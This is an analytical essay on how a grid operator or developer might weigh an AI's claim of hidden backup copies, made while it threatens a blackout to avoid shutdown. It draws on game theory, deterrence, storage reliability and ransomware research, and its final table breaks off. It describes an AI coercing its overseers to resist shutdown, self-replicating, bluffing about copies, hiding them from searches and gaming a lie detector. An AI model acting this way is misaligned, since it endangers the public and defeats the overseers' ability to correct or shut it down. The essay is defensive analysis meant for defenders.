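# Bluffing about backups: what could show that an AI has hidden copies, and how to weigh the claim

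## What an AI claims when it says it has backups

An AI makes a claim of redundancy when it says it would survive the loss of the computers its overseers know about, because copies of it exist elsewhere. The claim matters most when it comes with a threat. Suppose an AI runs in a single data centre and has gained access to the control systems of the power grid that supplies it. The AI demands that nobody shut it down, and threatens a blackout if the grid operator refuses. The operator points out that a blackout would shut down the data centre too, once the emergency generators ran out of fuel. The AI answers that copies elsewhere would survive.

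No AI is publicly known to have coerced anyone in this way. Anyone judging such a claim has to borrow ideas from nuclear deterrence, data storage and power supply, where people have argued about reserves and backups for decades. These ideas apply only imperfectly to AI.

The defender is whoever must respond to the claim, which here is the grid operator and in other cases is a developer or a government. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who wants to copy the AI must copy them. A hidden copy is a running instance of the AI, or a stored set of its weights, that the defender does not control and cannot locate. A bluff is a claim to have backups, made by an AI that has no working hidden copy. An AI that is wrong about its own backups can bluff without knowing it. This case is dangerous because such an AI would carry out its threat as readily as one whose copies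 work.

### Why a believed backup strengthens the threat

Someone who makes a threat has to carry it out or back down only if the other side refuses to give in. The biggest problem with threats, according to Slantchev's lecture notes *National Security Strategy* (2014), is that the party making one may have no incentive to follow through. The economist Thomas Schelling brought this problem into the theory of conflict in 1960, as Myerson (2009) recounts in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*. The problem is acute for an AI with no copies, because following through means switching itself off.

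Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an AI scores permanent loss as −100 and dropping its demand as −20. Without a copy, carrying out its threat scores −100, so the AI should back down. With a copy that it gives a 90% chance of surviving, the expected score is −10, and the threat becomes worth carrying out. The break-even chance of survival is 80%. This assumes that the AI counts a surviving copy as its own survival, which is a guess about AI systems. The operator can do the same calculation, but has to rely on its own belief about the copy, so an AI with no copies gains by claiming some.

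The backup also blocks the operator's obvious counter-move of disconnecting the data centre before the AI acts. Wohlstetter (1958), in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, similarly argued that nuclear deterrence requires the ability to strike back despite an attack, and that the number of weapons owned beforehand is a poor guide to that ability. He considered a popular example in which ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers were enough to deter the Soviet Union. Even with the bombers at ten separate sites in very strong shelters, he put a bomber's chance of surviving the attack directed at it at around one in a million. The analogy is imperfect because everyone in 1958 knew that the American bombers existed, whereas the existence of hidden copies is in doubt.

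An AI without backups can still make a credible threat. Slantchev shows that a threat can work even if it would hurt the threatener more than the target. In his simplified version of the Cuban missile crisis, the United States would lose 10 from war and the Soviet Union 5. The Soviet Union still backs down, because it loses only 2 by doing so and because the Americans, who would lose 15 by ignoring a direct challenge, would fight. Each side considers only its own losses when choosing between its options. By the same logic, an AI that expects to be deleted whatever it does has little to lose from a blackout, with or without copies. Exposing its bluff about backups therefore weakens the threat but may not remove it.

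### Five statements inside one

"Copies elsewhere would survive" bundles together at least five statements, each of which adds something to the ones above it:

1. The AI's weights exist somewhere outside the data centre.
2. They are on hardware able to run them.
3. A copy is already running there, or would start unaided.
4. That copy shares no critical dependency with the known system.
5. It could act on the threat, in this case by attacking the grid.

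If the operator finds network records showing that the weights left the building, that establishes that the weights exist elsewhere, but not the other items on the list. Weights do nothing by themselves. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a technical risk report, defines self-replication as deploying a complete, functional replica, which requires the weights, the application code and a runtime environment. The replica also needs hardware. Smaller open models run on one or two rented graphics processors, according to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), while the most capable models may need specialised infrastructure and much more equipment. The same network records should therefore worry the operator more if the model is small.

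A stored copy may also have become unusable. In *A Fresh Look at the Reliability of Long-term Digital Storage*, Baker, Shah and colleagues describe latent faults, which are damage that goes unnoticed until somebody tries to use the copy. Disks decay, file formats go out of use, and people lose decryption keys. An AI whose copies have failed in this way could sincerely believe that it has working backups.

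A working backup does not always take over by itself, as Heathrow Airport found. The airport had three independent electricity supply points, but the *North Hyde Review Final Report* by NESO, which operates Britain's electricity system, found that the layout of the airport's internal network meant that losing any one of them would cut power to some critical systems. An incident at North Hyde cut off one supply point on March 20, 2025. Passenger Terminal Today reported that the airport had a plan for switching to the other two, but that the switch would take 10 to 12 hours by the airport's own estimate, which the energy companies did not know. An outsider who judged the airport's backup by counting supply points would have been wrong, and counting an AI's copies could mislead in the same way, because a copy that a person has to start is no use in the first hours of a blackout. An AI also needs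 separate arrangements to restart. In October 2026, Inc. Russia relayed an OpenAI disclosure about an internal model that considered setting up an outside job to restart itself and decided against it.

A healthy copy running far away may still have no way into the grid. The AI in the data centre had particular access, which the copy may lack and the operator can revoke. Surviving an attack was only one of six hurdles Wohlstetter listed for a retaliatory force. The survivors also had to receive a decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get through its defences and destroy the target. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly lists replication onto new hardware and the ability to deter attempts to regain control as separate examples of what an AI's persistence would require.

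The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*, a set of tests for autonomous replication, splits the problem a little differently, into obtaining weights, replicating onto computers, obtaining resources and persisting. *RepliBench* treats failure on the components as evidence that a model probably cannot replicate, but does not claim that success on all of them guarantees that it can. The same caution applies to the five statements, and doubts compound along the list. If an operator gives each statement an 80% chance, assuming that the ones above it hold, the full claim has a chance of 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

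How much of the list has to be true depends on what the operator is worried about. If the worry is that the AI will black out its own building, even an idle file may be enough to make it willing, provided it expects somebody to run the file one day. If the worry is what happens after the operator cuts off the data centre first, a hidden copy matters only if it can run and reach the grid.

### Copies that fail together

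The statement about shared dependencies is the easiest to underrate, because a large number of copies sounds so reassuring (or, to a defender, so alarming). Suppose the AI has three hidden copies and each has a 10% chance of failing in the blackout. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. Now add a 5% chance of a common-cause failure, meaning one event that disables every copy because they share something. The chance of losing all three becomes

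0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.05095,

or about 0.051. That is some fifty times higher, and nearly all of it comes from the shared event. More copies hardly help:

| Hidden copies | Chance of losing all, independent failures | Chance of losing all, with a 5% common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.145 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.060 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.051 |
| 10 | 0.0000000001 | 0.050 |

An AI with ten copies is barely safer than one with three if all the copies rely on the same cloud account or encryption key. In the running example, the first shared dependency to check is the grid, because the AI proposes to black it out and any copy that draws power from it is likely to go down too.

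Storage engineers have often met this problem. Baker and colleagues cite a six-month log of 368 disk drives at Berkeley, in which a single power outage accounted for 22% of all machine restarts. They also describe a New York data centre destroyed on September 11, 2001. Its operations switched correctly to a second site across the river, which had a copy of the data. But the second site depended on the same staff, who could not get there because of the chaos in the streets, and eventually it could not keep running unattended.

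They put numbers on the effect with a simple model. For a mirrored pair of drives with a check for silent damage three times a year, the chance of losing the data within 50 years is 0.8% if faults are independent. If one fault makes the next arrive ten times sooner, the chance rises to 7.8%. For *r* copies their estimate of the mean time to data loss is

MV × (α × MV / MRV)^(r − 1),

where MV is the mean time to a fault in one copy, MRV is the mean time to repair it, and α is a correlation factor that equals 1 for independent copies and shrinks as faults become more correlated. Each extra copy multiplies the expected lifetime by α × MV / MRV. With their disk figures, a fault every 1.4 million hours and a repair in 20 minutes, an independent copy multiplies it by about 4 million. At the strongest correlation they consider, it multiplies it by about 10.

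Baker and colleagues call their treatment of correlation a vast simplification, and it covers decades of disk wear rather than a blackout lasting hours. Their percentages should not be applied to hidden copies, but the direction of the effect probably carries over.

A system with intact copies can also fail to recover from them. In *Redundancy Does Not Imply Fault Tolerance*, Ganesan, Alagappan and colleagues (2017) tested eight widely used storage systems that keep the same data on several machines. They introduced a single fault in one block of one file on one machine. Although the other machines still held good copies, four of the systems could lose data, five could become unavailable and three could return corrupted data without warning. All eight crashed in many cases where they could have repaired the fault from an intact copy. In Redis, one of the eight, the lead machine could spread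 its corrupted data to the good copies. Ganesan and colleagues were looking for failures, and they recorded whether each kind occurred at least once, not how often it occurs in normal use. They also acknowledge that replication can handle the loss of a whole machine. Still, professionals built these systems to survive faults, and an AI's improvised backups would not obviously do better.

A defender can learn something about what a hidden copy would need to run without finding one. Baker and colleagues suggest running a system in isolation to see what breaks. If the operator isolates the known AI and it stops working without some outside service, a hidden copy with the same set-up probably needs that service too.

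### How much a piece of evidence should count

Defenders will seldom get proof of any of the five statements. They will get evidence that makes a statement more or less likely, and Bayes' rule says by how much. It starts from the prior probability, which is how likely the statement seemed before the evidence came in. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the statement is true than if it is false. Written in odds, the rule is a multiplication:

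odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio.

Suppose 1 in 50 cars at a garage has a leaking head gasket. A chemical test changes colour, which is a positive result, for 90% of the cars with a leak and 9% of the cars without one. The likelihood ratio of a positive result is 90 / 9 = 10. The odds of a leak start at 1 to 49, so after a positive result they are 10 to 49, a probability of about 17%. Counting cars gives the same answer. Of 5,000 cars, 100 leak and 90 of those test positive, as do 441 of the 4,900 without a leak, and 90 out of 531 is about 17%. Although the test is decent, a car that tests positive probably has no leak, because leaks are rare. If the test changed colour equally often for cars with and without leaks, the ratio would be 1 and a positive result would leave the odds unchanged.

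The operator has to work out the likelihood ratio separately for each statement about hidden copies. The network records from earlier are much more probable if the weights exist elsewhere than if they do not, so their likelihood ratio for that statement is high. Once the operator accepts that the weights are out, the same records may be about as probable whether or not a copy would start unaided, so they should hardly change the operator's view on that question.

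The AI's own claim is also evidence, and its likelihood ratio depends on how likely AI systems without copies are to make the same claim. Slantchev makes a similar point about states in a crisis: when the defender is known to be resolute, weak challengers have less reason to escalate, so a challenge is a stronger sign that the challenger is tough. A bare statement that copies exist is cheap talk, meaning that it is equally easy to make whether it is true or false, and an AI without copies has a strong reason to make it.

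## When a bare claim carries information

Game theorists study such messages with cheap-talk games. In a simple version for hidden copies, the AI knows whether it has a working copy. It makes a demand, then either claims to have copies or says nothing about backups. The operator cannot check whether a copy exists and has to decide whether to give in.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the operator loses 25 by giving in. If the operator refuses, it loses 100 if the AI has a working copy, because the AI then goes through with the blackout, and 0 if the AI has no copy, because the AI then backs down. An operator who puts the chance of a copy at *p* expects to lose 100*p* by refusing, and should give in when *p* is above 25%. Say the operator's initial estimate is 20%, so it intends to refuse.

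### A claim that any AI would make

Suppose the operator takes claims at face value, giving in to AIs that claim copies and refusing the rest. Every AI will then claim copies, whether or not it has them, because claiming is the only way to get what it wants. A claim then has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the operator's estimate at 20%, so the operator should refuse. The operator cannot keep taking claims at face value once it understands why AIs make them.

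If the operator refuses no matter what the AI says, no AI gains by changing its message, and the operator has no reason to start listening. Game theorists call a stable outcome like this an equilibrium. It is a pooling equilibrium if honest and bluffing senders behave alike, and a separating equilibrium if they behave differently, so that the receiver can tell them apart. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* slides, every equilibrium is uninformative when the sender always wants the receiver to take the same action.

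An operator who ignores the claim still puts the chance of a copy at 20%, rather than treating the claim as false. A 20% chance is high when being wrong would cause a blackout.

The same words can be informative when the two sides want the same thing. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) describes a company, Rayco, deciding whether to give Sally a demanding job or an easy one. If Sally would be miserable in a job that doesn't suit her, she tells the truth about her ability and Rayco believes her. Now suppose the demanding job pays better, so that Sally wants it even if she would do it badly. This changes only one number in the paper's payoff table, the value of the demanding job to a low-ability Sally, from 0 to 2, but Rayco can then learn nothing from what she says about her ability. Similarly, an AI that wants its work preserved has a reason to mislead an operator it is threatening, but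 not a technician who asks about backups before routine maintenance.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that talk can be informative but vague when the sender's and receiver's interests partly conflict. Suppose an AI's reserves lie somewhere on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and the AI wants the operator to overestimate them by 0.1 (any more might provoke an expensive hunt). Precise figures would be useless, because the AI would inflate them and the operator would discount them. But the AI can credibly say "small" or "large", with the border at 0.3. The operator takes "small" to mean 0.15 on average and "large" to mean 0.65. An AI exactly at the border wants the operator to believe 0.4, which is equally far from both, so either word serves it equally well. AIs below the border do better with "small" and AIs above it with "large".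 If the AI wants to exaggerate by 0.25 or more, no border works and the operator learns nothing. An AI threatening a blackout probably wants to exaggerate by a lot.

All this assumes that AIs lie whenever it pays. Farrell and Rabin note that people seem to lie less than game theory suggests, and some AIs may be the same. Suppose that every AI with copies claims them, but 30% of the AIs without copies refuse to bluff. A claim then raises the probability from 20% to

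0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7) = 26%,

which is just enough to make the operator give in. The AIs that do bluff benefit from the honesty of the others. To use this calculation, the operator would need to know how often AIs bluff when the stakes are real, which may differ from how often language models bluff in experiments.

### Why the two sides can't just talk it through

A blackout would be bad for both sides, so both seem to have good reason to sort out the facts beforehand. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states fail to do this. Suppose two states are dividing $100, each would lose $20 by fighting, and each has a 50% chance of winning all of it. Each expects 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 from war, so both should prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. If both are sure they would win, each expects $80 from war, and no split of $100 can satisfy them both.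 They could fix this by sharing what they know. Fearon argues that they fail to do so because each has private information and a motive to misrepresent it.

He then took a simple model in which one state decides how much to demand and the other decides whether to fight, and let the second state make an announcement first. If the second state gives up nothing by making the announcement, the demand and the risk of war are the same whatever it says, setting aside cases where the first state picks its demand at random. The reasoning is the same as for the operator. If some announcement led to a smaller demand, every state would make it.

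Listeners who discount talk for this reason will sometimes discount a true warning. On July 18, 1914, the German foreign secretary predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Three days later, the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Such statements had little effect on German leaders, who knew that Russia had a reason to exaggerate, but Russia did go to war.

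Negotiation may be harder still if the hidden fact is about strength. *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024) distinguishes private information about the cost of fighting from private information about who would win. If only the costs are private, a mediator can propose a split in proportion to strength that both sides prefer to war. If strength is private, no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace, because weak parties would exaggerate their strength to get a bigger share, and the only way to discourage them is to make anyone who asks for more accept some risk of war. A hidden copy lowers the AI's cost of fighting if it makes the AI willing to lose its data centre. It also changes who would win if it can keep attacking after the operator disconnects the data centre. So the operator has less reason to rely on negotiation if the copy can act.

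In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies Fearon's theory to AI systems that have roughly human-level power, can reason strategically and have goals that conflict with humanity's. He gives seven reasons why the capabilities of such systems are unusually hard to estimate. Several are about how well an AI would fight. For example, he points out that nobody knows how to turn a benchmark score into a chance of victory, that AIs would have different strengths and weaknesses from humans, and that they may make decisions in nanoseconds. These reasons matter less for hidden copies, because whether a copy of the weights sits on some machine is a more ordinary factual question, and investigators can look for traces of it.

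Goldstein's other reasons apply better to claims about backups. There has never been a war between AIs and humans, and there is no record of how many past claims of redundancy were true, so both the 20% starting point and the likelihood ratio are guesses. Goldstein also says that AIs often behave unpredictably in unfamiliar conditions, so even a long record of claims made in tests might mislead. Conflict with an AI may also be mostly digital, so there may be no equivalent of an airfield to photograph. He adds that people have little insight into how AI systems reach their decisions. Better insight would help the operator tell whether the AI believes it has copies, but the AI could be wrong.

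Goldstein considers the objection that both sides might find victory equally hard to predict, and so might still agree on the odds. This objection is weaker for hidden copies, because an AI that has made copies usually knows more about them than the operator does.

Goldstein also suggests that bluffing may have a larger effect than usual because people are so uncertain about AI. This is true only if the bluff counts as some evidence of hidden copies. A claim with a likelihood ratio of 2 moves an operator who starts at 50% to 67%, but moves one who starts at 1% only to 2%. Goldstein's worry about human overconfidence seems at least as serious. He expects many people to assume that AIs will always be docile, and so to put their own chance of victory at 100%. An operator who puts the chance of hidden copies at exactly zero will stay there, because zero odds multiplied by any ratio are still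 zero.

### Why an AI with real copies may keep quiet

We have assumed so far that an AI with copies wants the operator to know about them. But a claim can prompt the operator to search, and only an AI with copies has something to lose from a search, so it also has a reason to hide them. Fearon describes the same two motives in states, which exaggerate their strength to win concessions but hide it when revealing it would make them vulnerable.

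His example is Japan in 1904. Russian leaders believed they could almost certainly beat Japan, and refused to compromise. The Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces than the Russians realised, and knew how far its own army had improved. It might have got a better deal by making this known. But it kept quiet and attacked, because the Russians had no reason to believe a mere announcement, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have reduced its chances.

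If AIs with copies often keep quiet, an AI's claim to have copies can be evidence that it has none. Suppose 20% of AIs have copies and a quarter of those say so, while half of the AIs without copies claim to have some. Out of 100 AIs, 5 claim truthfully and 40 bluff, so about 11% of those making the claim (5/45) have copies. Of the 55 that say nothing, 15 have copies, or about 27%. The likelihood ratio for having copies is 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.5 for a claim and 0.75 / 0.5 = 1.5 for silence.

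An operator who trusted these numbers would give in to the AIs that say nothing, because 27% is above the 25% break-even point, and refuse the ones that claim copies. This pattern would not last, because an AI without copies that knew how the operator was interpreting claims would keep quiet too. If all of them did so, only true claims would remain, and the operator would start giving in to claims. Then the AIs without copies would all start claiming again. The table shows each stage, assuming that a quarter of the AIs with copies claim to have them at every stage.

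| AIs without copies that claim to have them | Chance of copies after a claim | Chance of copies after silence | Operator gives in to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 11% | 27% | Silent AIs |
| None | 100% | 16% | Claimants |
| All | 6% | 100% | Silent AIs |

The cycle stops only when the operator responds to claims and silence in the same way. With these numbers, that happens if between about 19% and 44% of the AIs without copies claim to have them. The probability that an AI has copies is then below 25% whether it claims or stays silent, so the operator refuses in both cases and no AI without copies gains by switching. A claim might still shift the operator's estimate by a few points, but it does not change the decision. The share of AIs with copies that claim may not stay at a quarter, because once a claim gains them nothing, they have no reason to make one and risk a search.

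An operator should therefore be wary of the rule that AIs with real backups don't boast about them. The rule might hold for AIs that have never heard of it, but an AI that knows the operator uses it can exploit it by saying nothing.

### Why silence does not give the AI away

According to a well-known argument, silence should be damning when a sender could prove the truth. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces this line of work to 1981 papers by Grossman and Milgrom, in which people can withhold information but cannot lie.

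Suppose an AI is equally likely to have 0, 1, 2 or 3 copies, can prove the number for free, and wants the operator to think it has as many as possible. If every AI stayed silent, the operator would guess the average, 1.5. AIs with 2 or 3 copies would therefore prove their number. The silent ones would then have 0 or 1, an average of 0.5, so an AI with 1 copy would prove it too. Only AIs with no copies would stay silent, so the operator could infer from silence that an AI has none. Economists call this unravelling. If it applied to hidden copies, the operator could say "prove it" and treat a refusal as proof of a bluff.

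Unravelling fails if the operator can't be sure that the AI has any proof. Ronald Dye made this point about company managers in 1985. Investors don't know whether a silent manager is hiding bad news or has no news, so they can't assume the worst. Suppose 20% of AIs have copies, but only 40% of those can prove it. Out of every 100 AIs, the 8 that can prove it do so. Of the remaining 92, 12 have copies, so the lack of proof lowers the probability that an AI has copies only from 20% to 13%. An AI whose copy is out of contact, or whose only evidence is a file that anyone could have made, may well be among the 12.

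It also fails if revealing proof would hurt whoever reveals it. Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that when disclosure harms a company, for example by helping its competitors, managers disclose only news good enough to outweigh the harm. For an AI, the harm might be that the proof helps the operator find the copy. With the earlier scores of −20 for dropping its demand and −100 for permanent loss, an AI should stay silent if the proof would raise its chance of permanent loss by more than 20 percentage points. An AI with ten independent copies could perhaps risk exposing one, while an AI with a single copy could not. If so, a refusal to give proof is decent evidence against a large reserve, but weak evidence against a single copy.

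An AI can also decline to comment. Farrell and Rabin discuss a job candidate who knows which of two tasks is worth doing and will get a better job if she keeps this to herself until she is hired. In one equilibrium of their game she reveals the answer, but only because the employer treats everything she might say, including "I won't tell you", as pointing to one of the two tasks. They find this implausible because people who share a language can understand a refusal as a refusal. An AI might refuse to discuss backups whether or not it has any.

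### Adding an imperfect lie detector

Claims become more useful if the operator has some chance of catching a lie. In *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (2018), Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu add a detector to the cheap-talk game. The sender sends a message, the detector raises an alarm or stays quiet, and the receiver acts on both. The detector could be software or the sender's own tendency to give itself away. Its true-positive rate, β, is the chance of an alarm when the message is false, and its false-positive rate, α, is the chance of an alarm when the message is true. If the two rates are equal, the alarm is uninformative and the game is ordinary cheap talk. If the detector is perfect, lying is pointless and the game becomes one of provable disclosure.

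The main example is a network that contains both real systems and honeypots, which are decoys meant to attract hackers. The network's owner can make a honeypot look busy or a real system look idle. The attacker has a detector that raises an alarm for 90% of disguised systems (β = 0.9) and 30% of undisguised ones (α = 0.3). When 28% of the systems are honeypots, the owner disguises about 53% of the honeypots as busy and about 9% of the real systems as idle. The attacker believes a system's appearance when there is no alarm, and disbelieves it 83% of the time when there is one.

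In the model, the sender always wants the receiver to be wrong. This fits an AI that cares most about keeping its copies safe. If it has copies, it wants the operator to switch off the data centre and close the case, but if it has none, it wants the operator to worry about copies and leave it running. Suppose the operator can act as though copies exist or as though there are none. The first option means leaving the AI on during a wide search, for a loss of 25. The second brings a loss of 100 if a copy is at large and no loss otherwise. The starting probability is still 20%, and the detector has the same error rates as in the honeypot example.

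In equilibrium, 62.5% of the AIs with copies admit to having them, and about 16% of the AIs without copies claim to have some. (These figures come from the equations in the paper's appendix. The formulas in its main theorem for this kind of detector do not reproduce the honeypot example.) A claim now raises the probability of copies from 20% to 50% before the operator even looks at the detector, because bluffers have become more cautious. The detector then adds further information:

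| What the AI says | Alarm? | Chance of copies | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has copies | No | 88% | Acts as though copies exist |
| It has copies | Yes | 25% | Acts as though there are none, 5 times in 6 |
| It has no copies | Yes | 25% | Acts as though copies exist, 5 times in 6 |
| It has no copies | No | 2% | Acts as though there are none |

After an alarm, the operator is at the break-even point and chooses randomly between the two responses so that the AI can't exploit a predictable one. This plan gets the answer wrong a quarter of the time, whether or not the AI has copies and whatever it says. The detector lowers the operator's expected loss from 20 to 13.75. Pawlick and colleagues prove that the receiver's expected result under such a plan does not depend on the sender's behaviour, which is reassuring because real AI systems may not play the equilibrium.

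With these costs, the detector should affect the operator's decision only if their initial probability that copies exist is between 10% and 50%. Below 10%, they should act as though there are no copies even after an alarm, and above 50%, they should act as though copies exist even without one. A better detector widens this range.

A detector that makes AIs more truthful is not necessarily better for the operator. A more cautious detector, with β = 0.7 and α = 0.1, has the same gap between the two rates as the detector above. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad for the operator and the starting probability is in the middle range, senders tell the truth 75% of the time with the detector above and only 25% with the more cautious one. The operator still does equally well with either, because an operator who expects mostly lies can take each message to mean the opposite. Numerical results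 in the paper suggest that, for a given gap, the receiver does best when false alarms and missed lies are equally common, for example with β = 0.8 and α = 0.2.

In the blackout threat, by contrast, the AI wants the operator to believe in its copies whether or not they exist. If exposure brings no extra penalty, AIs with and without copies can both keep making the claim, so the claim alone again carries no information. The operator can still learn from the detector. With β = 0.9 and α = 0.3, the probability that the copies exist rises from 20% to 64% if the claim raises no alarm, and falls to about 8% if it does.

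All of these results depend on knowing the detector's error rates, which nobody appears to have measured for claims about hidden copies. They also depend on those rates staying constant. *Game-Theoretic Analysis of Cyber Deception* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2019) explicitly assumes that neither the sender nor the receiver can control how likely an alarm is. An AI that could practise against the detector might break this assumption. Suppose practice cut β from 0.9 to 0.4 without the operator noticing. A blackout claim that raised no alarm should then move the probability only to about 23%, below the break-even point, but the operator would still put it at 64% and give in.

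## When a demonstration separates real backups from bluffs

The operator can ask the AI to do something instead of judging what it says. The operator learns about copies from the act only if AIs with copies find it worth doing and bluffers do not. The economist Michael Spence developed this idea in the 1970s for the job market. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an employer pays $50,000 extra to workers it believes are able. A degree costs an able student $30,000 in fees and effort, and a less able student $70,000 because the work is harder for them. Only able students will then get degrees, so the employer can treat a degree as proof of ability, even if the course teaches nothing useful. If less able students could get the degree for $40,000, everyone would get one and the employer would learn nothing.

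A demonstration can therefore be risky for the AI and still not show whether it has copies. If the AI blacks out one suburb for an hour, it shows that it can reach the grid, but an AI without copies could do the same at about the same risk. Inviting the operator to switch off its data centre for a day would be more informative, because an AI without copies would risk never being switched back on, while one with working copies would lose little.

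Nobody appears to have modelled demonstrations of hidden copies. The closest worked model is about ransomware gangs that claim to have stolen data.

### Gangs that say they have your files

A ransomware gang encrypts an organisation's files and demands money for the key. Since about 2019, gangs have often claimed to have copied sensitive files as well, and have threatened to publish them. The victim may be unable to check this claim because the gang deleted the logs or nobody had set up monitoring properly. Like the grid operator, the victim then has to guess whether copies exist on machines it cannot see.

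*Deception in Double Extortion Ransomware Attacks* (Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, 2023) examines how gangs try to convince victims that they have stolen data. It describes six negotiations from the records of the Dutch police and a company that helps victims. In four of them, the gang simply asserted the theft in its ransom note, and none of the victims was convinced. Two paid anyway because their backups were inadequate, and the other two refused. The gangs published nothing from the two that refused, which suggests that the victims were right but doesn't prove it, because police officers told the researchers that some gangs publish only the data of large organisations.

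In the other two negotiations, the gang sent a list of files. One victim had good backups but realised that the gang had customer data, and paid to keep it private. The other went through the list, decided that the files were unimportant, and refused to pay, so the gang's proof backfired even though it was sound. The gang then published the files.

Meurs, Cartwright and Cartwright, in *Double-sided Information Asymmetry in Double Extortion Ransomware*, modeled this problem with a gang that does not know how much the victim cares about the data. Suppose half of the victims would lose 10 if the gang published their data, half would lose only 1, and any victim would pay 2 to get its files back. A gang with convincing proof does best by demanding 12. Only the first half will pay, so the gang gets an average of 6 per victim. Without proof, it can get 2 from every victim, so the proof is worth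 4 to the gang rather than 10. An AI that shows a hidden copy takes a similar risk, because the operator might learn that the copy is slow, out of date or unable to reach the grid.

File lists are also weaker proof than they look, because a gang that has broken into a network can often read the file names without copying the files. Publishing a sample proves that the gang has some of the files, but not how many more it has. Likewise, an AI could show that it had access to an outside computer without showing that a working copy of it runs there.

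### The conditions for separating and pooling

In the model that Meurs and colleagues published in 2023, the gang knows whether it has the data. It decides whether to send proof and how much to demand, and the victim pays or refuses. The model uses six quantities:

- α is the chance that the gang has the data, as the victim sees it beforehand.
- T is the extra loss the victim fears if the gang has data to publish.
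- kD is what it costs the gang to send proof when it has the data.
- kN is what it costs to send equally convincing proof without the data.
- V is the extra cost of recovering the files without the gang's key.
- L is the cost of paying a ransom on top of the ransom itself, such as legal fees.

Suppose the victim takes proof at face value, and that V is larger than L, so it will pay something for the key alone. It will pay up to V + T − L if it sees proof and up to V − L if it does not. Proof therefore raises the ransom by T. A gang with the data will send proof if kD is below T, and a gang without the data won't bother to fake it if kN is above T. The victim is right to trust proof when both are true:

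kD < T < kN.

Now suppose that every gang sends proof. The victim learns nothing from it, still puts the chance of theft at α, and will pay up to V + αT − L. If a gang sent no proof, the victim would assume that it had no data and would pay only V − L. Proof is now worth αT, so gangs without the data keep faking it as long as

αT > kN.

With T = 6 and α = 0.6, everyone sends proof if faking it costs less than 3.6. If faking it costs more than 6, only gangs with the data send proof, provided that they can do so for less than 6. In between, if real proof costs little, the model has no stable outcome, because Meurs and colleagues don't let gangs choose at random. Allowing random choice produces one. At a faking cost of 4.5, for example, half of the gangs without the data send proof. Seeing proof still raises the victim's estimate that the gang has the data from 60% to 75%, which makes proof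 worth 0.75 × 6 = 4.5, exactly what it costs to fake.

The full model has five stable outcomes:

| Who sends proof | Does the victim pay? | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Gangs with the data | Always | V > L and kD < T < kN |
| Gangs with the data | Only after proof | V < L and kD < T + V − L < kN |
| All gangs | Yes | V > L and αT > kN |
| No gangs | Yes | V + αT > L and (1 − α)T < kD |
| No gangs | No | V + αT < L and T + V − L < kD |

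(The third outcome can also occur when V is below L, if αT + V − L is above kN. For the fifth, the paper's formal statement has V + αT above L, but its reasoning requires the reverse.)

In the fourth outcome, even gangs that have the data send no proof. The victim already thinks theft is likely and pays accordingly, so proof would raise the ransom by only (1 − α)T, which is less than the proof costs. An AI that has hidden copies may therefore not demonstrate them to a defender who already takes the danger seriously.

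### What real attacks suggest

To see which outcome is most realistic, Meurs and colleagues set α at 0.6, T and L at 10 and V at 20. With these values, all gangs send proof if faking it costs less than 6. They think faking it usually costs less than that, and conclude that gangs probably signal theft whether or not they stole anything.

This conclusion depends heavily on judgement. The researchers infer that proof is easy to produce partly from gangs that claimed thefts they had probably not committed. But a gang can write a sentence in a ransom note whether or not it has the data, and such a claim failed to convince any of the four victims who received nothing else. File lists may be different. Most of the gangs that probably had data sent one, and both lists among the six examples seem to have been genuine. Perhaps a list is some evidence that a gang has the data, even if a bare claim is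 not. The researchers also found all four combinations of having or not having the data and signalling or not signalling. None of the five outcomes predicts all four by itself.

The paper's payment figures come from 452 attacks on organisations. Victims paid in 37.5% of cases with data theft and 28.9% of cases without it. The average demand after negotiation was about €1.77 million with theft and €135,000 without. These figures compare attacks with and without data theft, so they don't show whether gangs that prove they have the data get more money than gangs that only claim to have it. Even the comparison between theft and no theft is uncertain, because the paper's breakdown classes about half of the attacks as thefts and the other half as unknown, which leaves it unclear which attacks count as having no theft. Gangs may also take more trouble to steal data from rich victims, which could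 explain some of the difference.

The difference in payment rates has not held up well. A follow-up analysis of 429 attacks, cited in the paper on the double-sided model, found no significant effect of theft on how often victims paid, although victims whose data had been stolen paid about 5.5 times as much when they did pay. *The Ransomware Pricing Paradox* (Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, 2025) then analysed 481 attacks, drawn largely from the same records, and found that theft did not significantly predict payment after allowing for the victim's backups, the negotiation and any discount. Theft could still affect payment indirectly, because gangs that had stolen data were more willing to negotiate. They also gave smaller discounts. Theft therefore seems to affect the price more than the decision to pay, as expected from the model, in which gangs set the ransom at what the victim will accept.

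### Making proof harder to fake

Defenders might want to make false proof as expensive as possible. Meurs and colleagues show that this can help the criminals. In their example, T is 6, α is 0.6, V is 7, L is 5 and real proof costs 1. Raising the cost of false proof from 2.5 to 7.5 raises the average gang's payoff from 3.95 to 4.95, because only gangs with the data now send proof and victims can trust it. Splitting the average by type of gang shows who gains:

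| Cost of false proof | Who sends proof | Payoff with the data | Payoff without the data | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | All gangs | 4.55 | 3.05 | 3.95 |
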